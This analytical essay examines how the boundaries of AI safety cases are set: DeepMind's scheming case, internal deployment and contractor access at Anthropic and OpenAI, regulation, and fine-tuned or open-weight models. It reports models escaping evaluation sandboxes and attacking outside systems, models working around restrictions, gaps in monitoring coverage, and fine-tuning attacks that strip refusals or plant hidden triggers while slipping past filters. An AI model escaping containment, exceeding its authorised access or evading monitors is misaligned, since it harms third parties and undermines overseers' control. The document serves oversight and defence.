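**System.** The top claim in DeepMind's diagram refers to "AI model X" in "deployment Y". The reviewers couldn't tell whether X was the language model alone or also included its scaffold, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. They also didn't know how many copies would run or how much each could do without approval. They had to draw their own diagram of the system, with eleven components, including the people who assign tasks, the memory store, the tool gateway and the incident response staff. By their count, DeepMind's tests examined only the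 language model.

That count is a little harsh, because the reviewers also describe the situational-awareness tests as tasks for an agent working on a Linux computer, so the model must have had some scaffold and some tools. More accurately, DeepMind tested the model in one set-up and didn't describe the set-up in which staff would use it.

The difference matters because the rest of the system can supply what the model lacks. For example, a model that is bad at finding out where it is running doesn't need that skill if its instructions describe the company's network. The reviewers judged that the stealth tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. They rated the second claim lower partly because the tests were narrow and partly because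 tools, memory and permissions might add to the model's abilities.

**Environment and users.** DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment". The reviewers didn't know whether this meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android, Chrome, Gmail and a large cloud business. They couldn't find out which teams would use the model, for which tasks or under whose supervision. Four months later, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, which shares two authors with the review, interpreted the claim as covering any internal deployment at DeepMind or Google. If that interpretation is right, the claim covers far more than DeepMind's evidence does.

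The missing description matters more here than it would for an inability argument that holds in any setting, because DeepMind's first branch depends on people watching the model at least as well as they watch employees. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* concludes that the case is arguably a control case under another name, and points out that a customer who acquires the model doesn't also get DeepMind's oversight. DeepMind therefore needed to say who reviews the model's work, who can stop it and how quickly, but the reviewers found none of this in DeepMind's paper.

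**Exclusions.** DeepMind's paper is mostly about severe harm "via scheming", but its top claim omits those words. Read literally, the claim also covers harm from a misaligned model that hides nothing and from a person who misuses the model. The reviewers understood that DeepMind worded it broadly on purpose because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. But the paper contains no separate argument for the other kinds of harm.

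Like the combination of human misuse and scheming, harm from honest mistakes had no clear place in the case. For example, a model with no hidden goals might make an error in important code that the engineer checking it doesn't notice. DeepMind's researchers have listed mistakes as a separate category of risk elsewhere, so they hadn't overlooked them, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether this case was meant to address them.

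The reviewers recommended that DeepMind either narrow the claim to scheming in a stated setting or add arguments for the other routes to harm. Narrowing would take much less work and would make the claim match the argument. But it would leave mistakes and combined misuse with no argument unless DeepMind covered them elsewhere. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* includes a question that helps reviewers check for this: "Does the case become coherent only by narrowing the system boundary?"

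The period of validity was a smaller problem. DeepMind's case covered immediate successors to the model within four months, but it gave no measurable conditions for ending that period early.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The first branch of DeepMind's argument depends on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting the premise. They looked for counterexamples and described two in detail.

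On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. The reviewers cite an estimate that this may have cost the British economy up to £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the stock market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

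In the reviewers' analysis, the important factors were that the change went through a privileged route straight to millions of computers or to a live market, and that the ordinary checks failed to stop it. Nobody at either company needed to be stealthy. A misaligned model with access to such a route might need only to make one harmful change that looked normal enough for a reviewer to approve.

CrowdStrike's outage is the stronger example because it almost certainly contradicts the premise. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the $1 billion threshold the reviewers set for severe harm, so it doesn't contradict the premise by their definition.

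I don't think DeepMind could convincingly dismiss both as accidents that fall outside a case about sabotage. Checks that miss a harmful change made by accident will often miss the same change made on purpose.

A saboteur would still have to know which change would do the damage, and that takes some of the situational awareness DeepMind tested for. Two disasters chosen with hindsight also can't show how often ordinary checks fail. But DeepMind claimed that severe harm was impossible without exceptional stealth, and one good counterexample is enough to undermine that claim.

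The examples also show why the environment entry matters so much. The stealth a model needs depends on where people have put it. A model that drafts meeting notes would need a great deal to cause a disaster, while a model that writes updates for Android might need very little. Write *s* for the model's stealth and *s\**(*d*) for the least stealth that would be enough for severe harm in deployment *d*. If the argument rests on stealth alone, a case that covers several deployments holds only if

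*s* < *s\**(*d*) for every deployment *d* in scope.

The model therefore has to fall below the lowest threshold among the deployments covered. For a single research team, that threshold might be close to the level of a top human. For all of Google, it would be that of the product or system with the weakest checks and the widest reach. DeepMind used a single threshold without stating which deployments it applied to.

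### Whether the reviewers applied a fair standard

The reviewers judged the case as if DeepMind had used it to decide on a deployment, but they acknowledged that it might have been research. They brainstormed 14 possible purposes, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation. The evidence about its actual purpose is mixed. DeepMind cited the case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public summary of the model and its tests, which suggests that it played some part in the release. But in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, DeepMind described its capability levels for misalignment as "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and attached no explicit criteria for accepting risk.

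Several of the criticisms are much weaker if the case was research. "Model X" and "deployment Y" are sensible placeholders in a template for other people to fill in, and a methods paper wouldn't be expected to include a log of hazards at Google. Some of the missing documents may also exist inside the company. The reviewers said the gaps reflected the state of the field and weren't peculiar to DeepMind, and they commended the company for publishing its tests.

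The reviewers credit DeepMind with having already raised 10 of their 20 objections to the argument. Those 10 are about the strength of human oversight and the quality of the tests. DeepMind hadn't raised the mismatch between the broad top claim and the narrower argument. This is only one case, but it suggests that authors who are good at doubting their evidence can still overlook problems with their scope.

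Even in a research paper, DeepMind could have removed much of the uncertainty with a few sentences stating that the case was a demonstration, that X was the model in the tested scaffold, and that Y was use by a particular group of researchers. These sentences would have revealed nothing sensitive. The reviewers accept that developers may need to withhold details such as network layouts and monitor designs, provided they state that the material exists and what part it plays in the argument. The omissions also slowed the review. The reviewers wrote that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing descriptions before going further.

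DeepMind has since changed its approach. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the review, introduced a formal capability level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it can get around "basic oversight mechanisms", a lower bar than matching the stealth of a top human. DeepMind will then periodically assess the remaining risk from misalignment, including from "high-risk internal deployments". It requires a safety case only at higher levels, which concern a model's ability to speed up or automate AI research. A newsletter commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new level's definition "notably vague" and objects that it isn't clear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

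## Internal use, training and contractor access

A system card mostly describes the model that customers are about to receive. By then the company has trained the model, tested it with some safeguards switched off and often used it to work on the company's own code. It may also have paid outside contractors to talk to the model. A safety argument whose boundary starts at release covers none of this. Google DeepMind did intend its scheming safety case to cover internal deployment.

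Even careful writers can confuse internal and external deployment. Buhl and colleagues wrote that they "primarily had in mind internal deployment", although safety cases could also inform decisions about internal deployment. The sentence makes sense only if the first "internal" should have been "external".

The threats before release differ from those afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards attempts that score well. A model that learns programming this way runs commands on the company's computers before anyone has finished testing it. It could learn to cheat the grader, escape its sandbox or corrupt data that the company will use to train later models. Staff then give the model access to private code and internal systems, which a public chatbot never has. With contractors, the main worry is misuse by the contractor. Someone who wants help with a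 weapon could take a job rating a model's answers and reach a version without the filters applied to paying customers.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August report, reproduces the company's list of eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. Six would most naturally happen inside an AI company:

- doing deliberately poor work across safety research
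- undermining particular safety projects
- hiding backdoors in code
- poisoning the training data of later models
- copying itself out of the company
- running unauthorised copies of itself on the company's computers

The other two are interference with research at rival developers and interference with government decisions. Anthropic also claims that external use is less likely to lead to catastrophic harm than internal use, at least for misalignment that it already knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. If so, a safety case for the public product would cover the smaller part of the risk from misalignment. For misuse by people, external use is probably the larger risk, because a public product has far more users than the company has staff.

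### Harm during evaluations

To find out whether a model has a dangerous skill, testers usually have to remove the safeguards that would stop it from using the skill. An hour of testing can therefore be more dangerous than an hour of public use.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on its own models with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, as reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

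A safety case for a released product could cite the results of such an evaluation without arguing that the evaluation was safe to run. The harm also fell on Hugging Face, which wasn't a user of the models under test, so an analyst who thought of the environment as "our users" would have missed that harm.

Anthropic similarly found four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the open internet. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, explains that Claude was told during the evaluation that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but that a configuration mistake had connected it. The models ran without the cyber safeguards of released products, and some attacked real systems.

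The earliest of the four happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic didn't discover it until August, months after its February report, which covered Opus 4.6, had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low. thezvi adds that one evaluation gave models unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. This weakens any argument that Anthropic's monitoring would detect misbehaviour.

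Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes new controls to stop the company's own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intended.

Outsiders have little way of knowing how often such things happen. In a September letter to Anthropic's chief executive, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that the company hadn't answered his question about how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container. Five weeks later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described some lesser incidents, including cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't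 have, or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

### Anthropic's contractor platforms

Developers pay people to write prompts and to compare and rate a model's answers, then use the ratings to train the model. Anthropic runs platforms for this human feedback. In May 2025 it began deploying models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers screened none of the conversations on the human-feedback platforms.

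About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, an average of roughly 2,700 each, according to Anthropic's August report as covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with a model. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic admits that many of those vendors had no screening "capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", its label for people who might try to make known chemical or biological weapons. In a footnote, it concedes that before April 2026 such a person could probably have been hired by a vendor, and that a job as a red-teamer would have been enough.

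To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |
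| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although they found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The review is decent evidence about the 62 but weaker evidence about the red-teaming transcripts. According to Anthropic, a red-teaming job was a likely way in for an attacker, and an attacker with that job would produce transcripts that looked like red-teaming. If ten of the 378 had been real attempts at misuse, and staff drew their sample of 30 from those 378, they would have missed all ten about 43 per cent of the time. Anthropic could have read the remaining 348 in a few days. The review also depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right transcripts.

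The February report came out while the gap was still open. Anthropic now writes that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has revised its rating of the chemical and biological weapons risk that its models posed in February from very low to low. The August rating for misalignment also moved from very low to low, but because of the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic maintains that its arguments about misalignment probably still support a rating of very low, and attributes the change to greater uncertainty.

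Contractors caused a second incident on the same platforms. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few people at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, a much stronger model than Opus 4.6, with no blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. The contractors took no model weights or customer data.

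### The technical fault and the boundary error

Two separate mistakes led to the February rating, and fixing one would not fix the other. The technical fault was a software flag, meant only for internal use, that switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find the affected traffic later without returning to the raw transcripts. The boundary error was that the February report left the human-feedback platforms out of its analysis.

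| | The report covers the platforms | The report leaves them out |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers are running | The conclusion is true and has support | The conclusion is true by luck |
| Classifiers are off | The author has to find evidence that they are running, and may discover the fault | Nobody has a reason to look, as happened in February |

The fault was already about nine months old when the report came out, so the boundary error didn't cause it. Even if the authors had covered the platforms and found the fault at once, they would have shortened the gap by only about two months. The boundary error's more serious effect was a published rating that Anthropic now considers wrong.

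Covering the platforms might not have been enough either. An author could have written "classifiers screen all contractor traffic" as an assumption without testing it. Because the fault had stopped the logging, searching the logs for dangerous conversations would have found nothing from the contractors, the same result as if they had behaved well. The author would have needed to send a test request through a contractor's account and watch what happened.

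The February argument about known weapons relied on classifiers and on the vetting of users whom Anthropic had exempted from them. The contractors were in effect exempt users whom Anthropic hadn't vetted, so neither safeguard applied to them. Anthropic organised that report by threat and, within each threat, by model. This may help explain the omission, because that structure doesn't require a list of the ways in which people reach a model.

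Anthropic wrote that the discovery implies an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This inference is right, because a company that has missed one access route with 50,000 people on it has probably missed some smaller ones. Jurkovic and colleagues, the outside reviewers from METR, could not have helped here because they reviewed only the section on misalignment. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and expect to work under different terms in future. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can request an external review of the whole report, but according to The Next Web, it has not done so.

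### How Anthropic covers Model 2

Some models are never released, so an assessment triggered by release would never cover them. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions" that it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. Anthropic staff use Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic tasks and generating data.

Anthropic describes Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. It scores about 1.5 points higher on the company's capability index, with wide error bars. The gap is larger on CoBench, which tests whether a model can diagnose technical problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. thezvi reports that Model 2 solved 62.8 per cent of them, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent.

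The August report covers Model 2 and Mythos 5 in the same argument about misalignment, and has a separate passage on how it treats unreleased models. Anthropic now carries out a review before staff start using a new model. It first deployed Model 2 internally on a limited basis, in places with better controls.

The evidence for Model 2 is thinner than for a released model because it hasn't been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release. The review before internal use was much shorter and consisted mostly of discussions among the people responsible. Much of the evidence in such a review comes from versions of the model saved partway through training. thezvi welcomes the review but suggests that if widespread internal use is the most dangerous step, the main review should come before that step rather than before release.

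Once staff are using a model, Anthropic relies heavily on other Claude models to read the records of what it did. The coverage is uneven:

- One monitor reads all the extended reasoning and output from the most common agent scaffolds, for most internal users, and a 5 per cent sample of other work that involves tools.
- Another reads a quarter of the prompts and outputs from the most common coding scaffolds in which the model might take a consequential action.
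- For other internal API traffic, the sample is 0.2 per cent if tools appear to be involved, with a further 0.02 per cent of all traffic.
- Researchers read about 50 of the most worrying records a week.

"Internal use" covers several settings with very different amounts of monitoring, so an argument that holds for the common coding scaffolds may fail for an unusual one. Anthropic concedes that a model with enough situational awareness could in principle predict some of what the monitors don't cover. It has since extended its monitoring to most other forms of internal work by frontier agents.

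An analysis that includes Model 2 can still leave out some kinds of harm it could do. thezvi points out that the threat model covers deliberate harm but not honest mistakes or sloppy code. He thinks the damage at OpenAI in July was mostly a side effect of what the models were trying to do. An analyst could therefore consider the right model in the right setting and miss the most recent example of serious harm.

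### OpenAI's rules for training and internal use

In its training guidelines of 28 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI called for safety documentation. This documentation supports the decision whether to let a reinforcement learning run continue, a decision made long before release.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes the procedure, in which the training team writes an argument covering three technical subjects. On alignment training, the team explains how it has looked for tasks that reward cheating and whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. On containment, it describes the sandbox and the attempts to break it. On monitoring, it shows that its systems catch known kinds of misbehaviour and that somebody has to respond within a set time.

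Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The argument next goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research, any one of whom can veto the run. Those in charge of the run are accountable for the argument and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants this to count in their performance reviews.

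If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically. A new problem that might invalidate the argument, such as a security flaw, should trigger a plan for pausing all related runs. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its findings and notify affected outsiders as soon as possible. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that a company should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading another model, so that it can undo the effects.

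The dissenting report is meant to counter the authors' bias, as the reviewers of DeepMind's case also tried to do. It would help most with scope if the dissenter could object to what the argument leaves out as well as what it contains. Everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model, although OpenAI says internal oversight bodies should see the documents and auditors should have enough access to check them. OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them. They concern reinforcement learning, so a company could follow them fully and still have 50,000 contractors using an unfiltered model.

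OpenAI's November account covered release as well as training. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives some of the details. OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring shows that a model has reached the internet anyway. For research workloads, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so.

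The 35 seconds begin when a person or program gives the instruction. Anthropic's January evaluation ran to completion and then went unnoticed for about seven months. A safety case for training that relied on fast shutdown would therefore also need evidence about how quickly the company notices a problem, which usually takes longer than the shutdown itself.

### Internal use in American and European law

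California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of this risk. These requirements would therefore cover Model 2 even if Anthropic never released it.

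Contractors fit the Act less well. It defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, but excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. The access given to people who rate answers for training seems to fall under that exclusion. It is unclear whether their access counts as internal use, since the Act doesn't define the term. A lawyer who followed the statute closely could end up with the same gap as Anthropic's February report.

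New York's legislature instead passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a frontier model, except for training and evaluation. Internal use and public release therefore came under the same duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act apply once a model is placed on the market, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before that point. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the articles, says a developer's duties should not apply to its own use of a model if that use is purely internal, isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, should always be subject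 to the relevant duties. Lawyers could dispute how these provisions apply to a model like Model 2, which is not for sale but may write much of the code behind commercial products.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to assessing systemic risk across the model's whole life, including development before release. This earlier start makes the Code a better guide than the Act to what a safety case should cover, but its commitments apply only to models that are on the market or on their way there.

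| | Staff use of an unreleased model | Training and evaluation | Contractors who rate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Covered | Partly covered, through the developer's framework | Unclear |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Covered as deployment | Not deployment | Probably not deployment |
| EU AI Act | Unclear | Excluded before the model is on the market | Probably excluded before the model is on the market |
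| EU Code of Practice | Covered if the model is heading for the market | Covered if the model is heading for the market | Covered in principle, as part of development |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines systemic risk to include severe harm from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the company's most advanced models. OpenAI's processes for assessing and reducing that risk have a narrower scope. They apply to "covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally" and also apply "in some cases internally with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms".

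SB 53 gives the circumvention of oversight as one example of a risk from internal use, but OpenAI's sentence covers only that example. An employee who used an unfiltered model to plan an attack would seem to fall outside it, because the model would not have circumvented oversight. Like DeepMind's top claim, OpenAI's definition is broader than the work that supports it. OpenAI may well handle such a case elsewhere, since it keeps a separate Preparedness Framework that goes beyond the legal requirements in "some cases". But a reader who has only the *Frontier Governance Framework* can't tell which internal cases those include.

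### Whether assessing internal work would stop research

Researchers at a frontier company constantly start new experiments, and most come to nothing. One objection to requiring a safety case for each experiment is that the company would have time for little else.

The outside review of DeepMind's scheming case took about four person-months. At that rate, reviewing 50 exploratory models a year would take about 17 full-time reviewers, which a company that spends billions on computers can afford. Reviewing 5,000 experiments a year would take nearly 1,700. By this rough estimate, the objection is weak for new frontier models but strong for ordinary experiments. Delay also matters, because a model that waits two months for a review may be out of date by then.

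The usual reply is that a company can stage its assessments by capability and access. OpenAI's three sets of precautions roughly do this, as does Anthropic's decision to start Model 2 where controls are better. A fuller version might look like this invented scheme.

| | Isolated computers | Company systems | Contractors, customers or the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more capable than a model already assessed | One standing argument for all such experiments | The standing argument, and a test that monitoring works | A separate argument for each access route |
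| More capable than any model already assessed | A short review before the run continues | A limited trial, then a full review | A full safety case |

Most experiments would fall into the top left cell and require almost no extra work. The company would write the standing argument once, and researchers would only have to confirm that their experiment met its conditions. Careful reviewers would spend their time on the few models in the bottom row and on the ways outsiders get in.

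Staging works only if the company puts each experiment in the right cell. The company can't be sure how capable a new model is before testing it, and Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer detect improvements. A sensible rule would place a model in the bottom row unless tests show that it belongs in the top one.

Anthropic's mistakes were about access, which looks easier to establish. Its staff believed that the January evaluation of Opus 4.6 had no internet connection, so this scheme would have given it the least demanding treatment available. The separate argument for the contractor platforms would probably have relied on classifiers that weren't running. Both mistakes were easy to detect. Before each run, a program could try to reach an outside website from the sandbox, and another could send a harmless test phrase through each access route to see whether the filter blocks it. These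 checks take seconds, and evaluators who work inside the company could confirm that somebody runs them.

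## Fine-tuned models, open weights and stolen weights

The checks that would have exposed the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms work only on computers that Anthropic controls. They also depend on everyone using a model Anthropic has tested. A customer of a fine-tuning service gets a copy with different weights, and someone who downloads or steals a model can change its weights without telling the developer. Test results for the original model may be badly wrong for these altered copies.

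OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested it on long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer. A copy that the researchers had trained further beat the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. The zero was accurate, but it reflected the released version's refusals rather than a lack of ability.

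### A model and the family of models reachable from it

Call the original model *M*. Suppose someone has a budget *b* of training data, compute (processing power) and skill, and write *R*(*M*, *b*) for the set of all models they could make from *M* with that budget. Let *c*(*X*) be how capable a model *X* is at some dangerous task, and let *T* be the level at which that capability becomes unacceptable. A developer could make either of two claims:

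- about the model: *c*(*M*) < *T*
- about the family: *c*(*X*) < *T* for every *X* in *R*(*M*, *b*)

Leaving a model unchanged takes no resources, so the family includes *M* itself, and the claim about the family implies the claim about *M*. The reverse doesn't hold, as the biology questions showed.

A family claim has to state the budget it allows for. With an unlimited budget, someone could overwrite every weight and train a dangerous model from scratch, using nothing from *M*, so no developer can truthfully claim that nobody could make its model dangerous. The claim also needs a date, because the same budget will probably produce a larger family next year even if the weights stay the same. Chips get cheaper, and stronger models become available to write training material, as OpenAI's o3 did for part of the gpt-oss study.

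Testing can disprove the claim that a model's whole family of modified copies is safe, but it can't prove it. If a red team makes 20 modified copies and one is dangerous, the claim is false. If all 20 are harmless, the most capable of them gives only a lower bound on how capable a copy a more skilled team could make. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers who plan to publish a model would have to reason about a distribution of possible variants, not a single system. The framework lists eight kinds of modification, including fine-tuning, merging the model with another one, and pruning, which removes parts of the network. New tools can also make a copy more capable without changing its weights.

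Some safety arguments are more likely than others to remain valid after the model is modified. An inability argument backed by a red team's further training of the model covers the family of models that can be made from *M* with the red team's resources. Claims that the model refuses dangerous requests, or that it behaved well in alignment tests, usually apply only to *M* itself.

### Fine-tuning services

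In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues showed that a customer could undo a hosted model's refusals for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, and the resulting copy complied with harmful requests that the original had refused. Training on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened the refusals, though less severely, so a customer with no bad intentions could end up with a less safe model and not know it.

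Fine-tuning can change more than whether a model refuses requests. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On a small set of chosen questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. In another version, the model misbehaved only when the request contained a particular trigger, so a test without the trigger would have missed the problem.

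The study matters for safety cases because the harm appeared outside the subject of the training data. A developer who tested the fine-tuned copy only on that subject would have checked its code and missed its opinions about humanity. An alignment assessment of the original model would not have helped either, because the fine-tuning changed what the assessment had measured.

One obvious defence is to inspect what customers upload. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi et al., 2024) tested this defence on GPT-4. The fine-tuned copy acted on harmful instructions 99 per cent of the time, yet it passed safety tests and evaded both inspection of its training data and filters on requests and answers. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor et al., 2025) demonstrated attacks on OpenAI's service in which every training example and every later exchange looked harmless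 when read alone. These attacks got correct answers to harmful multiple-choice questions, a much easier task than getting long laboratory instructions. Even so, a safety case can't rely on a filter that examines each item separately.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses the success of such attacks to argue that restricting open-weight models is misdirected, because the same vulnerability exists wherever a company offers fine-tuning. The paper is right about the vulnerability, so a company that offers fine-tuning needs a family claim even if it never publishes weights. But the paper understates what a company can do about a modified copy on its own servers.

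The developer's most useful power as host is to limit how much fine-tuning a customer can do. It decides how many examples a customer may upload and how long the training may run, so it can write those limits into its family claim. A red team can then attack through the real service under the same limits. If the red team failed, that wouldn't prove the claim, but the argument would at least assume the same limits that customers face.

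Claims about the filters can also hold for modified copies of the model if the developer runs the filters on those copies too. A filter is a separate program, so training the model doesn't change how the filter works, but it can change what the filter has to detect. Given Halawi's result, a developer could reasonably claim that its filters catch harmful content in plain language, but not that they catch all harmful content.

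Claims about refusals and alignment need new tests for each copy. A developer with thousands of customers would have to automate these tests, and they might miss a trigger like Betley's. The developer can also withdraw a copy, but only after someone notices a problem, as with OpenAI's 35-second shutdown.

### What a developer loses by publishing the weights

Most of the host's powers disappear once the weights are on somebody else's computer.

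| Can the developer ... | Fine-tuning service | Published weights | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| choose when others first get access? | Yes | Yes | No |
| limit the modifier's budget? | Yes | No | No |
| see the training examples? | Yes | No | No |
| test the modified copy? | Yes | Only if the modifier shares it | Only if the thief shares it |
| filter requests and answers? | Yes | No | No |
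| withdraw the copy? | Yes | No | No |

The top row shows the main difference between publication and theft. A developer who publishes can finish its tests first, while a thief might take a model that nobody has finished testing. After publication, the developer can't change the copies people have downloaded, whatever it discovers later. It therefore needs all its evidence before it publishes, and that evidence has to be about the family.

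According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), malicious actors may be able to study an open-weight model to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models, which are harder to probe directly because of the provider's monitoring. A safety case for a closed model could therefore lose some support when the same company releases the weights of a related model.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

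Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how dangerous a determined attacker could make gpt-oss-120b. They described this attacker in unusual detail. It has technical expertise, strong reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing time, but it can't train a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's best internal training methods. They trained one copy of the model on biology, with a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles, with a browser and a command line. Further training brought refusals close to zero while preserving performance on general benchmarks.

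They compared the results with the threshold for "High" capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known threats. Their main point of comparison was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below High.

The biology copy beat o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The hacking copy scored below o3 on every test. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints, including o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned copies did not reach High in either field. These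 findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

OpenAI argued that the best copy it could make was no more capable than o3 and that, in the notation above, *c*(o3) < *T*. The second claim relies on OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3. The margin may have been small in biology, because OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in that field a few weeks earlier.

The first step depends on how well the researchers searched for dangerous copies. They list reasons they may have missed more dangerous ones: the training sets were fairly small, the software around the model was simple, and they didn't try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They did try several other ways to improve the hacking copy, but none added more than four percentage points.

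An attacker's chance of success also depends on how many attempts they can make. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many, but one trying to go unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't. The same copy of the model could therefore be dangerous in the first case and fairly harmless in the second.

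Despite its limits, the study is the best public example of a developer testing a family claim before publishing a model. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer is known to have reported such tests before release. The study's conclusion can't carry over to newer models, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

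### Removing knowledge before training

OpenAI measured what fine-tuning could add to a finished model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed hazardous material from the training data to try to build a model that would be hard to make dangerous.

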